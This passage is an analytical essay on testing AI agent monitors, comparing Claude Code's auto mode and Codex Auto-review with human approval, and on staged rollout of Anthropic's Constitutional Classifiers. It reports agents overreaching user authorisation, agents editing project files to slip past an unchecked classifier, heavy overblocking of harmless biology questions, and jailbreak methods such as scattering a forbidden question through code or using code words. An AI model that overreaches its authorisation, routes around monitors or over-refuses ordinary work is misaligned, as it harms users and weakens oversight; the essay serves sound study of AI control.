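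On the 160 test versions, two of the eight guardrails made no errors. Qwen3Guard, which was built to detect harmful content rather than to police agents, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. An operator who used a general safety filter to police an agent would get much the same result. The 80 forbidden versions come from only 40 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, even the guardrails with perfect scores could have a miss rate of up to nearly 4 percent if the versions are independent, and up to 7.5 percent if they aren't.

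Jing and colleagues then used 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where the software determines the right answer. One of the two previously perfect guardrails, based on the model Qwen3.5-27B, got 99.1 percent right. The other, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23 percent. Running both in sequence removed the first guardrail's single wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests that the first had correctly allowed.

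They also found that the system can block an action without the monitor judging it. With one way of asking for the verdict, a smaller model let none of the 80 forbidden actions run, but in 58 of those cases its answer was in a format the software couldn't read, so the system blocked the action by default. The system completed only 10 of the 80 permitted actions. Testers should therefore count unreadable answers separately from refusals.

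The kind of evidence matters as well. *SameFact*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact. When an explicit rule changed from permitting an action to forbidding it, six AI models became 84 to 95 percentage points more likely to say "block". When the changed fact was whether someone had authorised the action, the increase was 38 to 69 points, and for consent or scope it was 31 to 47. All six models also responded less to the changed fact when they had to take the action or stop than when they gave a safety verdict. So a test should put the question to the monitor in the same form as the live system does.

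Some guardrails judge an action by what influenced it, since an attacker's text in a web page or file can steer an agent. But influence is a poor measure of whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up Alice's account number with the bank's own tool. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 such cases and moved the needed detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The payment stayed the same, but it scored as more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to a recipient the user had never authorised.

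Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether an agent would still take an action if outside text influenced it less. It blocked 47.1 percent of authorised actions and 36.3 percent of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, because the 240 runs of each kind came from only 24 cases. But the results give no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones, which is a minimum requirement for a guardrail.

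Even the wording around an action can change a monitor's verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 agent steps, half of them harmless, and replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes. After the change, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model acting as the monitor, blocked the harmless steps 23 percentage points more often. It blocked every harmful step before and after, so a test that counted only missed harmful steps would not have detected the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, hardly changed its verdicts, so operators need to test their own monitor for this effect rather than rely on results from another.

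Sometimes a monitor can't use the relevant fact because its input doesn't include it. Wu and colleagues paired 102 dangerous tasks with safe versions that had the same request and command. In the dangerous version, the tool that the command ran would secretly destroy a file. An AI approver that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8 percent of the safe versions. When it also received a report of what the command had done in the sealed copy, it blocked 1 percent of them, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 percent. A stricter threshold could not have reduced both the harm and the number of safe tasks blocked.

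### Why agreement with past labels can mislead

The easiest validation set to obtain is a record of human reviewers' past decisions, but in such records, whether an action was authorised usually correlates with its surface features. Suppose reviewers judged 1,000 force-pushes and found 950 of them unauthorised. A monitor that blocks every force-push would agree with the reviewers 95 percent of the time, but it would wrongly block all 50 that users had asked for. Users' past approvals have a similar problem, because Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and a monitor that never blocks would agree with them 93 percent of the time.

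*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agreement with test labels can come from surface features alone. Programs that used only the form of a text, such as its length, reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public test sets for AI judges. The researchers also edited scientific claims and asked seven AI judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict about 95 percent of the time when an edit left the right answer unchanged, but changed it only 32 percent of the time when the right answer changed. The study isn't about agent safety, but a monitor can have the same fault, and checking only that its verdicts are consistent won't reveal it.

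The same problem appeared in a system for labelling brain-scan data. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent choose a label for each item and then decide whether to accept it, repair it, leave it or pass it to a person. When the agent could also see another system's proposed label, its agreement with the reference labels rose only from 86 to 87 percent, while its agreement on what to do rose from 41 to 83 percent. Some of that second increase was inevitable, because an agent can't object to a proposal it hasn't seen. Still, a developer who tracked only the labels would have missed it. In another part of the study, a program that repeated its first answers scored perfectly on the original cases and zero once the deciding evidence changed.

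A validation file should therefore include matched pairs in which only the permission differs, and a monitor should get credit for a pair only if it gets both halves right. In the force-push example, the monitor that blocks everything would score zero. Each pair counts as one case for the 3/n rule.

### Who should run the tests?

The developer has the live traffic, the incident logs and the monitor, so it is usually best placed to measure the false positive rate. But it also picks the test cases, settles doubtful labels and decides what to publish, and it may lose money if the monitor fails. Its tests can show that the monitor works on cases the developer thought of, but they provide little evidence about other cases.

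Academic researchers have no commercial product to defend, but they often can't get access to the real system. Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct one guardrail's signal from its published description because the code wasn't available. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode on their 102 dangerous tasks, using an OpenAI model as the classifier in place of Anthropic's, and 63 percent of the tasks ended in harm. They had designed the tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. The result shows a real blind spot, but it doesn't measure the product's miss rate. Wu and colleagues also built both the test and the rival system that did best on it, so academic researchers can have a stake in the results too.

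A contract can give a paid outside tester access to the real classifier, its settings and the incident records, and the tester can bring in attackers who had no part in building the classifier. But the developer usually decides how long the tester has, which parts they may attack and whether anyone else reads the report. A tester who hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient. The developer and tester can reduce these problems by agreeing before the test on the version, the pass mark and the tester's right to publish. If testers have no right to publish, a developer could hire three and mention only the one who found nothing.

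An independent body can keep a secret test file and hold every developer to the same pass mark, as British law provides for tools that detect terrorist or child abuse content. It is the only one of these testers whose results allow a fair comparison between products. But it rarely has an operator's live traffic, so it can't tell a bank or software company how many harmless cases the monitor will block there. The file also becomes less reliable as a test, because developers learn something from every score, so the body has to limit attempts and keep replacing cases. The result applies only to the version tested, and a developer can change a monitor's instructions in an afternoon.

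The operator can run the monitor in shadow mode on its own traffic while an outsider draws the sample and reviews the blocks. Someone other than the developer should hold the harmful test cases that the developer hasn't seen, and a separate team should attack the monitor. When a wrong block delays a programmer by five minutes, the developer's own figures and a few weeks of shadow mode may be enough, since the programmer will notice the errors and complain. But a family whose benefit payment stops can't see the monitor's error rates or find out how many other payments it has wrongly stopped, so an outside test should be required before that monitor can block.

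## Is the monitor better than the human check it replaces?

To decide whether a monitor should take over approvals, we need to know how well people were doing the job as well as the monitor's error rates. A monitor with a 17 percent miss rate is an improvement for a programmer who had switched every check off, but not for one who used to read each command carefully. In 2026, auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex took over approvals from users of those coding agents. Anthropic also tested people on the same task.

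### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's classifier doesn't check many of an agent's actions, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. It also doesn't check commands that match a narrow rule the user wrote in advance, such as one that permits a particular test command. But Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because an agent could do almost anything under them.

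The classifier's second stage rechecks whatever the quick first stage flags. This greatly reduces wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. In Anthropic's March figures, the second stage cut false positives from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the miss rate rose from 6.6 to 17 percent on real overreaching actions and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on synthetic data leaks. The first stage had therefore caught more than half of the actions missed in each set, and the second stage let them through.

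The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to talk the classifier into approving an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also read the explanations and tool output. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version in use can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

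In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history. Users have a large advantage over the monitor here because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

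Returning to manual approval after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, guards against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. But it sends the most suspicious sessions to a person who may not have approved anything for hours. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the run ends.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. The company meant it for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully.

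Auto mode became generally available on 10 July and the default on individual and team plans on 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic's other apps followed later. *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) reports that when the company merged its Cowork and chat apps in September, the new app still asked for approval by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

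In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) checked the documentation and found that auto mode was the default mode on every Claude Code plan by 12 November, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. The exceptions include scripted runs, organisations with settings for US health-privacy law, and anyone whose settings turn auto mode off.

In under eight months, the monitor went from opt-in to the default for people who had never chosen it, which changed what it was replacing. Someone who had switched off all checks gained protection by moving to auto mode in March. The August default also moved people who had been reading their prompts and had little reason to select manual mode, since it was already the default. The monitor then had to be compared with whatever checks users were actually making, rather than with no check at all. Anthropic's August evidence addresses that comparison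 only for Claude Code, although the October change extended the default to apps where people do other kinds of work.

### What were people's approvals worth?

Anthropic reports that by August, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, and many no longer saw prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

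A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, though. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.99 percent of actions. OpenAI's Auto-review, which examines every request it gets, approves about 99 percent. Testing whether people read the requests requires showing them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

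| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5 percent of those it allowed. Adding a person who clicks through prompts therefore does very little to make up for the monitor's misses.

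Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the 95 percent interval for the testers runs only from about 12 to 16 percent. The study's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, calls them "paid developers". Either way, they worked in an environment built for the study, and people probably take more care when their own project or database is at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody knows how large either effect was, but a developer with three times the testers' catch rate would still have caught only 41 percent.

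The choice of commands is a more serious limit. A clearly dangerous command suits the classifier, which can often detect the danger in the text. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were harder to catch because they depended on what the user had meant. Knowing their own intentions would help people most with such commands, but the study didn't test them. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence about the monitor than they appear to be.

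The comparison also leaves out false positives. A monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the testers or auto mode stopped in these sessions. Gusto, a payroll company, had at least one denial in about 10 percent of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if a session had about 26 actions, a false positive rate of 0.4 percent would by itself produce at least one denial in about 10 percent of sessions.

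### Why human checks decay

The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. But other research gives good reasons to expect that individual testers also catch less as a session goes on.

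People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had participants look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. Harmful commands may be much rarer than 1 in 100.

Alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alarms after many needless ones, works in the same direction. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they answered alarms more slowly when they had recently received more that needed no action. Permission prompts are also alarms that are almost always needless, and with coding agents, people call the result approval fatigue.

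A compromise that keeps the human reviewer and shows them the monitor's output risks automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those participants missed it more often than participants who had no aid. Similarly, a reviewer is likely to check less carefully when the monitor clears an action, even though the reviewer is needed to catch the actions it wrongly clears.

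Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a command from its approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only reported incidents, it can't show how often review works.

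Fewer and better prompts could therefore improve the human check. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start. Anthropic's study compared auto mode with people answering a stream of prompts, so it can't show whether the monitor would beat a human check with fewer and better prompts.

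### Did less harm happen in real use?

Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model re-graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

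These were real projects, but the comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers. Users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier systems may have been more likely to stay with manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

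Auto mode loses its advantage if the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions with the human check, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. The rates could plausibly differ, because a blocked attempt might be enough to get a session flagged. The auto mode group would then contain many sessions in which the block prevented the harm. Auto mode sessions can also run longer, which may bias the comparison against auto mode by giving the agent more chances to do damage.

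The grades may also be unreliable, because a model judged whether the user had asked for each harmful action, which is the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader makes the same mistakes, it will mark some unauthorised actions as requested, and auto mode will appear to cause less harm than it does. Anthropic reports no human check of these grades.

The outside tests compared auto mode with its earlier version, without human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the classifier also improved on unseen ones. Among the unseen attacks, the new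 version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The published results don't include how many harmless actions the stronger classifier blocks.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted in a web page or tool result. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance accounts for almost all of the result. In the same test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, from 19 percent with full access to 5.8 percent. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

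### How 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most unfavourable independent result for auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. In each, the user's goal is clear but its limits are easy to misjudge. For example, one request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other jobs had similar names. A fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorised. Working in Claude Code, the agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the unsafe changes through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

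Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the classifier never checked. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. That file was inside the project folder, so the edits skipped the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32 percent).

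In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most file edits. Switching to auto mode removes that check for edits inside the project without replacing it with an automated one. Version control can restore the old file, but that may not undo the damage if a live system has already read the edited one. Wu and colleagues' later study tested a version of Claude Code that still skipped the classifier for these edits.

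Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests contain different kinds of harmful action. A person had noticed something wrong in each of Anthropic's 52 cases, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Suppose the classifier misses 17 percent of the noticeable kind and 70 percent of the ambiguous kind. Its overall miss rate would be 22 percent if a tenth of harmful actions were ambiguous, and 44 percent if half were. To judge which figure is closer to its own miss rate, an operator needs to know how often its users give agents vague instructions.

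AmPermBench has its own weaknesses. It covers four artificial tasks, with one agent model and one run per request. The file clean-up task produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate is 64 percent. An AI model judged the actions, although a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. The study took place in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier using Apollo's attacks.

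More importantly for the choice between monitor and person, Ji and colleagues included no people in their test and compared auto mode only with no permission checks. The agent completed 42 of the 128 requests safely in auto mode and 38 without checks, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who remembers which job is theirs would have an obvious advantage on these requests, but people who approve 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands might not use that knowledge.

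### Auto-review in Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It can act freely inside the sandbox but needs approval to go outside it. Auto-review sends those approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would take six hours at half a minute each.

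Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer can read the output of the agent's tools and run its own read-only checks, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. It can therefore find out where a job's name came from, but it also reads text in which an attacker may have planted instructions. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews within a turn.

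OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, and Anthropic's auto mode caught 83 percent of real ones. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because the cases differ. OpenAI also reports no human result on its cases, so its figure doesn't show that the reviewer is better than a person.

To assess usability, Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved, and found that it did so 99.1 percent of the time. This treats the users' approvals as correct, although the same article lists approval without understanding among the risks of manual mode. The argument for replacing the user depends instead on how people behave when prompts annoy them. Some switch to full access, and a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with "python".

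Attacks outside the fixed test sets have succeeded against monitors of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and they don't present it as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### Which human check should the monitor have to beat?

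Hardly anyone reads hundreds of prompts a day carefully. If a monitor must beat the careful review that a human check is supposed to provide, a company could end up keeping a human check that is worse than the monitor. But beating tired users is too easy a test if the company's own prompts helped to tire them and it could have asked fewer and clearer questions.

The fairest comparison is with the best human check that would realistically take place if the monitor could only flag. That may be no review at all for a user who has switched off permission checks, or a careful reading of every change for an engineer who approves two a week to a live payment system. No study described here measures how well such an engineer reviews changes. Anthropic could estimate this by repeating the tester study with developers who work on their own projects, see only a few prompts, and know that some of the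 commands may be dangerous.

Whether the monitor is better than the human check may well depend on the kind of action, even for the same person. Someone would have to catch more than 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands to beat auto mode in the tester study, but only more than 30 percent of the ambiguous requests to beat the classifier. A careful developer who knows the project could beat the classifier on ambiguous requests and still miss more of the clearly dangerous commands than auto mode does.

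A default can make users safer on average and still make some of them less safe. Suppose careful users catch 95 percent of overreaching actions and everyone else catches 10 percent. Manual approval would match a monitor that catches 83 percent only if careful users made up about 86 percent of all users. That is a strong argument for making auto mode the default, but careful users who switched to it would catch fewer overreaching actions than they did by hand. They can return to manual mode, or keep auto mode and write "ask" rules for the few commands they want to read themselves. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

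## How is a monitor moved from flagging to blocking in stages?

Operators usually move a monitor from flagging to blocking in stages. They begin with offline tests and a period in shadow mode, then let it block in a limited set of cases, and only later make blocking the default. Each stage can reveal errors that the previous ones couldn't, and limits how many people those errors affect.

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones. The company thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, so it can afford to block about 0.9 percent of harmless actions at most. Its plan might look like this:

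| Stage | Start when | Stop when | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The test file includes cases the developers never saw | The monitor fails a pass mark set beforehand | Revise the monitor and replace the used cases |
| Shadow mode | The monitor passes the offline tests | It wrongly flags more than 0.9 percent of harmless actions, or slows the agents down | Return to offline tests |
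| Blocking for 1 percent of users | Reviewers have read the shadow flags, and someone has tested the off switch | Wrong blocks exceed the forecast, or people can't get past them | Return those users to shadow mode |
| Blocking for everyone, at very high scores only | Nearly all shadow flags above the high threshold were correct | Reviewers find a cluster of wrong blocks | Raise the threshold, or only flag |
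| Wider scope | Each new kind of action has passed its own shadow run | One kind of action exceeds its limit | Stop blocking that kind only |
| Default | The monitor beats the checks that users really make | Serious misses, appeals or opt-outs rise sharply | Restore the old default |

Offline tests are the best way to measure misses, but they are much worse at predicting wrong blocks. Shadow mode predicts those better. In two weeks the company's monitor would flag about 5,700 of 1.4 million actions, and reviewers could read all of them in about 48 hours of work, at half a minute each. They would also learn how much the monitor delays the agents and whether it crashes on unusual input. But because shadow mode doesn't actually block anything, it can't show whether agents find a safe alternative, users give up, or attackers change their methods after a block.

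The company can learn some of this by blocking for 1 percent of users. The monitor would wrongly stop about four actions a day, and the company could ask each of those users what happened next. It would learn very little about misses, because the same group would produce only one harmful action every ten days. The company should choose the 1 percent by user and not by action, because otherwise an agent that retried a blocked command would get through 99 times in 100. Choosing users at random is also better than asking for volunteers, who may be unusually patient or skilled.

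Blocking only at very high scores stops the most obvious harm while doubtful cases still go to a person. A monitor that outputs only yes or no, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, has no score on which to set a threshold. Its operator can instead start by blocking only the most dangerous kinds of action, such as deleting a live database.

When the company widens the monitor's scope, it should treat the monitor as new for each kind of action, because good results on deletions are weak evidence of how well it handles commands that publish code. Making the monitor the default then applies it to people who never chose it, as happened with auto mode, and makes going back harder. By then, the reviewers may have other jobs and users may have forgotten how to check a command, so changing a setting may not be enough to go back.

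The company should write down all these conditions before it starts, because after a month of work on a stage, the people running it will be tempted to accept a bad result as good enough.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against dangerous biological and chemical answers went through several of these stages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may help with, which allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turned the rules into example questions and answers, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

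In a bounty programme, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions past an early version of the monitor. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions of a given kind. But this version also refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product.

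Sharma and colleagues then added many more examples of harmless content and retrained the classifiers. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrong refusals below fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of long conversations. The improved version refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic when its rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With different rules that covered only chemical weapons, it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

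The 0.38 figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The evidence on misses also differs between versions, because people in the bounty programme attacked only the version that refused 44 percent of traffic. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers relied on automated tests, in which the guarded model blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts and the unguarded model 14 percent. An operator therefore can't combine the robustness of one version with the refusal rate of another as if both described a single system.

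The bounty programme also uncovered a programming error outside the classifiers: the model could send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test that recorded only whether the classifier flagged the answer would have counted those cases as successes. This is a good reason to test whether the block stops the output before relying on it.

Live use began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says these protections use Constitutional Classifiers to block a narrow category of weapons-related content, and sometimes block legitimate requests too. Anthropic reports that testers from the American and British governments attacked several versions and found weaknesses both before and after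 deployment.

### A cheap screen and a stronger second stage

By January 2026, Anthropic had found two kinds of attack that got past the old design. In one, the attacker scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and had the model reassemble it, so the request looked innocent. In the other, the attacker had the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked innocent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This made the attacks harder but cost about 50 percent more to run.

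To bring the cost down, they put a much cheaper check in front of it. This is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them. The researchers smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

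final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can have a low threshold for flagging requests because it doesn't refuse any by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares flagging a request to passing it up to a manager. The whole system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 chemical-weapons version.

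Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. If the system had been blocking, fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on would have been refused.

The researchers also organised an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, with about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that answers more than five of the eight target questions. They found no universal jailbreak, which would have to answer all eight in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The old design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, a rate almost four times as high. But with so few weaknesses, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one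 time in seven, even if every attempt were independent. The lack of a universal jailbreak also calls for caution, because bounty hunters found none for an intermediate version with two stages and no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools.

The size of the fall in wrong refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic says the new rate of 0.05 percent is 87 percent lower than the original system's 0.38 percent from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073 percent for their rebuilt version of the old design, which makes the fall about 32 percent. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent, but cost much more to run.

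### What a shadow flag rate measures

A flag rate is the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, whether rightly or wrongly. If π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 0.05 percent of traffic. The monitor might catch 90 percent of the harmful exchanges, in which case about a fifth of its flags are correct, or it might catch none of them, in which case every flag is a mistake. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much harm the monitor misses.

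The flag rate limits how many blocks could have been wrong. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate was no more than about 0.05 percent. Anthropic's summary describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured flags on all queries, so the rate on harmless ones may be lower. Someone would have to read the flagged exchanges to find out. They would also have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to find harmful exchanges that the monitor missed, ideally drawing more from those the probe rated as suspicious.

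An average flag rate of 0.05 percent can conceal a much higher rate among the people who most need the model. If 1 percent of traffic concerns advanced biology and chemistry, and all the flags are in that traffic, the monitor would block 5 percent of those exchanges. A chemist who asked 40 questions a day would have two blocked, while most other users would never see a refusal.

Shadow-mode figures also come from people who don't know that a monitor is checking their messages. Once it starts to block, honest users reword their questions, which may set off more blocks, and attackers use each refusal to work out what gets blocked. A month of shadow-mode figures therefore gives a forecast for the first day of blocking that may be poor by the third month.

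### Starting with a broad block

Anthropic reversed the usual order for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by first blocking nearly everything in some subjects and then narrowing the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and the classifiers couldn't yet separate dangerous research from ordinary questions. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

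Starting with a broad block and narrowing it later makes sense when a miss could do much more harm than a wrong block, because a monitor that starts broad makes fewer misses early on, and most of its errors are wrong blocks. Anthropic can apologise to a biology student it wrongly blocked, but it can't take back a method for making a pathogen once the model has given it out. A new model also has no traffic of its own for a shadow run, although its developer can try the filters on an older model's traffic. And because Fable 5's biology answers were blocked from release, nobody lost something they already relied on, whereas a bank that suddenly blocked nearly all foreign payments would disrupt customers who depend on them.

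But there were many wrong blocks. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that the model's filters diverted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from customers about blocks on harmless prompts that had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, because a session can contain many queries. But even at 20 queries per session, a rate of 0.05 percent would affect only about 1 percent of sessions.

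In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed constitution, and blocked biology queries fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked, so the company accepts that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

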